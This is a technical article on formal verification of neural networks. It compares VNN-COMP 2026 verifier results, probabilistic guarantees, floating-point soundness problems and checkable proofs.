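| Benchmark | What the networks do | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | classify malware | 120 | 121 |
| CORA | classify small images | 21 | 25 |
| Dist Shift | classify sheared digits | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | advise aircraft on turns | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP | classify sentences | 161 | 418 |
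| LinearizeNN | steer a taxiing aircraft | 14 | 59 |
| NN4Sys | predict quantities for computer systems | 26 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 | classify photographs | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | classify photographs | 0 | 139 |

The two zeros at the bottom are weak evidence of how often CROWN works, because the alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks and, to make them challenging, removed the images that plain CROWN could already certify. This left no easy proofs for a tool built on CROWN. The team applied a similar filter to a vision transformer benchmark, on which SuperSimple has no results. Without CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, SuperSimple's share of the winner's proofs rises from 34 to 41 percent.

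α-CROWN is tighter than the bound used in the filter, so it is a little surprising that it proved nothing on either benchmark. Hardware may be one reason. SuperSimple ran on 64 processor cores with no graphics card, while alpha-beta-CROWN had one, and each query was limited to only about 100 seconds. The gap in proofs therefore reflects the combined effect of alpha-beta-CROWN's search, its faster hardware for this kind of arithmetic, its cutting planes and, on smaller networks, its mixed-integer solver.

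safeNLP offers the cleanest comparison, because its proposers picked 1,080 queries at random and alpha-beta-CROWN settled every one, so the right answers are known. The networks have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. SuperSimple found all 662 violations and proved 161 of the 418 true properties. Each of its 257 "unknowns" was therefore a true property that the bounds were too loose to prove. Anyone who had read "unknown" there as "probably fine" would have been right every time.

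The same habit would have failed badly on SoundnessBench, whose designers built networks with counterexamples that gradient attacks struggle to find. The organisers accepted 45 counterexamples from alpha-beta-CROWN on this benchmark and none from SuperSimple. Because the networks are artificial, these results don't show how often violations are this hard to find in ordinary networks, but they do show that an attack's success rate on one benchmark doesn't carry over to another.

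safeNLP also accounts for nearly two thirds of SuperSimple's counterexamples. Without it, SuperSimple found 81 percent as many counterexamples as the winner on the remaining benchmarks, and 32 percent as many proofs. The attack still did much better than the bounds, though by less.

SuperSimple finished ninth of 13, ahead of some tools that do search, but this ranking overstates its performance. ACT, a branch-and-bound tool that ranked lower, made 799 proofs and settled seven more queries in total than SuperSimple, but lost points for wrong answers. SuperSimple also lost its points on one benchmark for the same reason. The rules weight every benchmark equally, regardless of its number of queries, which favours a tool that runs on many kinds of network over one that does very well on a few.

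Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 queries, 56 fewer than the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines known techniques, such as zonotopes, adjustable slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards.

As Kaulen intended, the baseline also identified a benchmark that is now too easy. It settled 149 of 150 queries on MalBeWare, so this benchmark can hardly distinguish modern verifiers any more. By contrast, even alpha-beta-CROWN left 209 queries on the regular track, about 6 percent, without an accepted answer.

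### Networks that exhaust the search

Kaulen also proposed a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, which uses six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, the method that adds an attack loss to an interval loss. Each data set and radius has an ordinary network and a wide one with more neurons per layer. Before the competition, Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The "highest possible" column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the network's robust accuracy if every unresolved image were robust.

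| Network | Timeouts | Certified accuracy | Highest possible | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 6.58% | 66.04% | 72.62% | 83.54% |
| Wide, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 14.33% | 60.28% | 74.61% | 85.37% |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 1.34% | 35.49% | 36.83% | 57.19% |
| Wide, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 1.32% | 34.60% | 35.92% | 57.74% |
| Ordinary, TinyImageNet at 1/255 | 2.36% | 27.81% | 30.17% | 41.21% |
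| Wide, TinyImageNet at 1/255 | 4.01% | 28.35% | 32.36% | 41.89% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries stayed open. At 1,000 seconds each, that comes to almost 35 days of computation without an answer.

Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training, because a better training method has limited practical value if proving its guarantees takes too much computation. The CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 support this view. The ordinary network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide one's. But the ordinary network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.04 to 72.62 percent, and the wide network's from 60.28 to 74.61 percent, so we don't know which is more robust. The wide network may score lower only because it is harder to verify.

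At 8/255 the argument is much weaker. The ordinary network's certified accuracy is almost 22 points below its standard accuracy, and a perfect verifier could recover at most 1.34 of those points. On nearly all the other images in the gap, the solver finished and the network was not robust.

A defender of Kaulen's view could argue that weak verifiers limit accuracy earlier, during training. The best weight for the interval loss depends on the verifier, so a stronger one might let people lower that weight at 8/255 and gain standard accuracy. That seems plausible, but we can't test it with the timeouts in the table, because they come from networks already trained to suit the existing verifiers.

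By the same reasoning, part of the bottleneck is a choice. Anyone who finds the timeouts unacceptable can increase the weight of the interval loss and accept a less accurate network. In 2018, training made up for weak verifiers. By 2026, people were relying on strong verifiers so they could train networks less restrictively, and had relaxed the training enough that these verifiers started timing out.

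For the competition Kaulen chose 60 of these queries, ten per network, and deliberately included many hard ones. Three of each ten had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and another three had timed out. The competition allowed an average of six minutes per query. These were the results for the five best tools:

| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 11 | 27 | 22 |
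| Vibecheck | 11 | 22 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 16 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 10 | 6 | 44 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 49 |

SuperSimple again matched the winner on counterexamples but completed no proofs. This shows that every proof that still separates one verifier from another required more than a single pass of bounds. It does not mean that bounds alone fail on most images for these networks, because Kaulen had selected for difficulty.

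### Guarantees with a probability attached

For networks too large for any of these methods, some researchers accept a guarantee that holds only with high probability. The best-known such method for classifiers is randomised smoothing, which runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common class. The guarantee applies to the new classifier defined by this majority vote, not to the original network.

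Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the winning class has a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the input of length less than

σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and length here means ordinary straight-line distance. If p is 0.84, the radius is about σ, and if p is 0.977, it is about 2σ.

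This theorem is exact. The uncertainty comes from estimating p from a sample, because nobody can compute it for a large network. The method can choose a lower limit for p that is correct with a probability of, say, 99.9 percent, and the certificate is then valid with at least that probability. If the sample can't establish that p is above one half, the method abstains, which is equivalent to returning "unknown".

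Smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so the number of unstable neurons or layers doesn't matter. It does require running the network thousands of times per image, even in use, because every prediction needs a new vote. The radius can also be smaller than it sounds. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 already gives a change of length 0.43, and the same change per pixel is longer in a larger image.

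In the last two competitions, the verifier NNV has used a different approach, based on conformal prediction. Its developers say, in a description included in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), that the method scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The simplest form of conformal prediction draws m random inputs from the allowed set, runs the network on each, and records the highest value of the output expression g. If one more input is drawn from the same distribution, the chance that its g exceeds the recorded value is at most 1/(m + 1), or one in a thousand for 999 samples, because each of the m + 1 draws is equally likely to be the highest.

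With smoothing, the guarantee covers every input within the radius unless the sampling goes wrong. A conformal guarantee concerns an input drawn at random, so exceptions can exist even when nothing has gone wrong. If a network violates its property on one millionth of the allowed set, a sample of 999 inputs would almost certainly miss the violation, and the resulting statement about random inputs would still be correct. But an attacker could search for the inputs that violate the property. The conformal guarantee therefore suits random disturbances, such as sensor noise with a known distribution, but it cannot replace a proof of local robustness.

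In the 2026 competition, NNV's successor n2v also offered a conformal method. The results have a single column for verified properties, so readers cannot tell how many of NNV's 1,028 were proved and how many were verified only probabilistically.

### How large a network anyone has proved things about

The largest network with deterministic proofs in the 2026 results is VGG-16, a 138-million-parameter classifier for full-size photographs. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. This is progress since 2021, when Beta-CROWN could not verify networks of that size.

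The result is also narrower than the parameter count suggests. The properties allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and when only one pixel can change, most neurons in the network are likely to stay stable. Eighteen proofs are also far too few to give a certified accuracy on ImageNet. And the competition's largest networks have hardly grown. They already had up to 140 million parameters in 2022, and VGG-16 was a benchmark again in 2025, when both nnenum (a complete tool) and NNV entered it.

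Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty in any case. The competition includes image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters and lattice-shaped networks with up to 67 million, but the first have only five inputs and the second only two. Its vision transformers have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, about one two-thousandth of VGG-16, and 3,072 inputs. On these, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties for changes of 1/255, after its team had removed the images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. (ACT reported proofs of all 200, and no other tool produced a counterexample.)

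Language models appear in the competition only indirectly. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The proposers generated reworded versions of a sentence, took the smallest box containing the resulting lists, and asked whether the small network gives every point in the box the same class. A proof covers only the small network on that box. If someone rewords the sentence in a way the proposers did not try, the language model may place it outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

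## Whether "proved" can be trusted, 2017 to 2026

The usual defence of incomplete verifiers is that they may fail to prove a true property, but anything they do prove is true. The published algorithms support this, but the guarantee is less certain for the programs people run, and the same doubt applies to complete verifiers.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, whichever tool found it. A proof can't be checked this way because it covers more inputs than anyone could run, and most verifiers print "proved" without evidence that an outsider could check. The user has to trust the verifier's code, any solver it calls and the arithmetic of the machine it runs on. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to NP-completeness, which makes it harder to prove that no violation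 exists than to show one.

### Rounding inside the verifier

The soundness proofs for these algorithms use real numbers, while computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Suppose the true maximum of an output is 0.25000001 and the threshold is 0.25. If rounding lowers the computed bound to 0.25, the verifier reports a false property as proved. In a search, the same rounding error can make the verifier discard a case that contains the only counterexample.

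Katz and colleagues knew about this problem when they built Reluplex. Exact fractions would have been much slower, so they used floating-point arithmetic with safeguards. From time to time the program measured its accumulated rounding error, and if the error was too large, it restored its equations from the original ones. They acknowledged that these safeguards did not guarantee soundness, so some doubt remains about the 130 aircraft proofs.

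Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this danger was real. For a network that somebody else had trained, they efficiently found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks on which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. The first finding matters more for everyday use because nobody had designed that network to make a verifier fail.

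*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) exploited numerical errors in the mixed-integer solver that a verifier relied on. Szász and colleagues later ran this attack against several tools. It fooled the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, and also RefinePoly, which adds mixed-integer programming to DeepPoly. It did not fool DeepPoly by itself or DeepZ. Szász and colleagues conclude that sound verifiers that rely on bound propagation don't have the weaknesses this attack exploits.

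This favours bounds that take little compute, but it only partly favours incompleteness, because Beta-CROWN with branch-and-bound is complete and its 64-bit versions passed the same test. The important difference is whether the verifier depends on a numerical solver. Some complete tools use one only occasionally, as alpha-beta-CROWN does when it applies mixed-integer programming to smaller networks, and those runs could bring the weakness back.

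The test was also easier for incomplete tools, because a verifier passed if it certified none of the first 100 test images, even if it answered "unknown" every time. Loose bounds offer some protection against rounding errors, since a bound well above the true maximum can still be valid after a small error. Jia and Rinard's constructed networks show that this protection is not reliable.

### The deployed network is a different function

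DeepZ and DeepPoly round every bound outward so that their own rounding errors don't cause false proofs. PyRAT, an abstract-interpretation tool from the French research centre CEA, also accounts for floating-point error. It can use graphics cards for large networks, but its developers claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU.

Outward rounding guarantees that the bounds contain the output of the real-number formula. The deployed network's output is slightly different because the network's software also rounds. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the formula correctly and practically sound if it bounds every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

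A verifier's proof can be wrong for the deployed network if the two add numbers in different orders. Single-precision arithmetic cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. Suppose a neuron adds 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴. In that order every step is exact and the total is 2, so even careful interval arithmetic gives the range [2, 2]. If the deployed software adds 2²⁴ first, then the two ones, then −2²⁴, both ones are lost to rounding and the total is 0. A verifier using the first order would prove that the output is at least 1, but the deployed network would output 0.

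In practice, the order of additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many images the network processes at once, and on parallel hardware it may vary from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding is sound for the deployed network if that network always uses one known order and the verifier uses the same order and number format. If the network could use any order, the interval the verifier computes in its own order may miss some of the outputs. The same failure affects DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN, because on a plain sum of constants they do essentially what interval arithmetic does.

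Verifying only the worst order of addition would require finding it, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard in general. They show that two obvious candidates, adding from the largest number to the smallest and adding in decreasing order of absolute value, do not always give the lowest total. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help either, because the deployed network would still round.

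They then altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on how it was run. One version classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run in PyTorch on a graphics card, scored 0.11 percent when it received images one at a time and 98.11 percent with ten at a time.

The team tested ten configurations of eight verifiers, some complete and some incomplete. All ten handled the version that was sensitive to batch size, but all ten certified images on a version that misbehaved when the precision changed. All ten also failed on a version that misbehaves only under a very rare order of additions, although this behaviour never appeared in the eight environments the team tried.

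Because these networks were built to deceive, the results don't show how often an ordinary network violates a proved property in use. The risk is most serious when the network's supplier may want to hide something. Using a complete verifier doesn't remove the risk, since complete and incomplete verifiers had both analyzed the wrong function.

The simplest remedy is to fix the deployment environment and verify the network for exactly that environment. This would also supply one of the written assumptions that aviation rules require. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option because its rounding error can be bounded. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) concerns certificates for the floating-point network itself, derived from limits on how fast its outputs can change.

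### Counterexamples planted on purpose

Verifiers can also have ordinary programming errors, which are hard to notice when no other tool can confirm or refute a claimed proof. In the 2023 competition, Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported proofs for every query about vision transformers. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. The competition usually checks claimed proofs against counterexamples found by participants, but no participant had found one for any of these queries. For the same reason, the competition can't rule out a similar mistake behind ACT's 200 vision-transformer proofs in 2026.

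Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, got around this by building networks with known violations. They trained each network to misclassify certain chosen inputs while resisting attacks elsewhere, and kept only the violations that strong attacks failed to find, including a gradient search with 1,000 random starts. On two networks, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 per coordinate from a correct classification. The benchmark has 26 small networks and 206 planted counterexamples, so any claimed proof of one of those 206 properties is false.

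Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which combines branch-and-bound with techniques from SAT solvers, each made ten false claims when splitting neurons. These claims covered every planted violation on two convolutional networks with average pooling, which replaces small patches of an image with their averages. The 2023 version of Marabou made 29 false claims on three other networks. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made none, though neither could run on the vision transformers. No verifier made a false claim on the fully connected ReLU networks or the ReLU convolutional networks without pooling.

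The errors in alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which treated the step between neighbouring patches as always equal to the patch width. When the two differed, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

So avoiding numerical solvers does not by itself make bound propagation safe. An incomplete tool using the same library would have computed the same wrong bounds, and SuperSimple, the baseline without search, relies on that library too. Comparing tools can also miss such a bug, since two verifiers that share a faulty component can both report the same false proof.

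Passing SoundnessBench is limited evidence of soundness, because a tool also passes if it times out or answers "unknown". Zhou and colleagues also included ordinary queries, so that developers could not assume every property was false. Kaulen and colleagues report that every query in the 2025 competition's version had a counterexample, which made false proofs easy to identify, but a developer who knew this could avoid errors by never reporting a proof. In 2026, five tools each reported 14 proofs on the benchmark's 60 queries and received no penalties for them.

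### When is a counterexample valid?

Rounding also makes some counterexamples doubtful. An input that violates a property by a tiny margin on one machine may not violate it on another. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both be correct, because one tool might prove the original property while another found a counterexample only to the relaxed version.

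In 2026 the organisers ran every submitted input through one fixed version of a standard program, on a CPU. The input had to lie exactly within the permitted set. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and could refute another tool's proof. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample could not refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the reference program also rounds, so its output may differ from that of the real-number formula.

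### What the 2026 error counts mix together

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties on the regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | many benchmarks, mostly safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Dist Shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
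| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The category combines false proofs with claims of a violation that lacked a valid counterexample, so this is not a ranking of unsoundness. Invalid counterexamples are much less dangerous, because anyone who runs the network on them will notice the problem. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug in the code for writing out counterexamples produced invalid ones, which contributed to the tool's poor result.

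SuperSimple's penalties are harder to interpret. SAT ReLU turns logical formulas with known answers into networks, and at least 13 of the 14 penalties are on queries that do have a counterexample. SuperSimple may have wrongly reported those properties as proved, or it may have correctly reported a violation but given an input that failed the check. The second is plausible because a valid input must consist entirely of zeros and ones, and a gradient attack can easily stop very close to such an input without reaching it. The published counts don't show which happened. The same ambiguity applies to NeuralSAT's penalties on safeNLP queries with genuine counterexamples.

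A low penalty count does not prove soundness either. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs by sampling and optimisation, then reports "proved" if the range it found satisfies the property. Its developer calls these answers unsound because the search may have missed the true extremes. The competition's rules give a guess that nobody refutes the same points as a proof, so SobolBox got credit for 204 proofs, 115 of them on ACAS Xu. It received only two penalties.

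### Proofs that someone else can check

A verifier could output a proof along with its answer, so that a much smaller program could check the proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added this to Marabou. The method records the steps of the search and turns them into a proof that no counterexample exists.

For the two-neuron network h, such a proof fits in a few lines. Property B says that h never exceeds 0.25, so a counterexample would need h(x) > 0.25. Split on whether x is positive:

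- If x ≥ 0, then h = −x, so x + h = 0. But x ≥ 0 and h > 0.25 add up to x + h > 0.25, which is a contradiction.
- If x ≤ 0, then h = 0, which contradicts h > 0.25 immediately.

Finding the right split and the right inequalities to add may take a long search, but checking them takes only arithmetic. The Farkas lemma guarantees that every linear system without a solution yields such a contradiction when its inequalities are multiplied by suitable numbers and added. A checker can do the sums with exact fractions, so rounding errors made during the search don't affect the check.

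Isac and colleagues report that producing the proofs added only a small overhead, and that checking them was usually considerably faster than solving the original query. Proof size remains a problem because a long search produces a long proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents algorithms that remove unnecessary steps. The best one reduced average proof size by 37 to 82 percent and average checking time by 30 to 88 percent. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes unfinished work on producing shorter proofs by reasoning about a simplified network.

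The user then has to trust the checker. Marabou's first checker was a C++ program, which raised the same doubts about floating-point arithmetic and programming errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a new version written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This version comes with formal guarantees about its implementation and a proof of the underlying mathematics, including the Farkas lemma.

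NeuralSAT developers Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen have also worked on the problem with Matthew Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. Ladner and colleagues cite this paper and the work on Marabou as part of a growing field, and name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. If proofs were compulsory, tools would no longer get credit for unsupported claims such as SobolBox's. But a proof about the formula might still not hold for the deployed network unless it also covered the deployed arithmetic.

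In principle, proofs from incomplete verifiers are easier to check. If a single pass of bound computation proves a property, a checker has only one case to examine and can recompute the bounds with exact fractions. A branch-and-bound proof needs evidence for every case the search closed, and a single query can produce hundreds of thousands of such cases.
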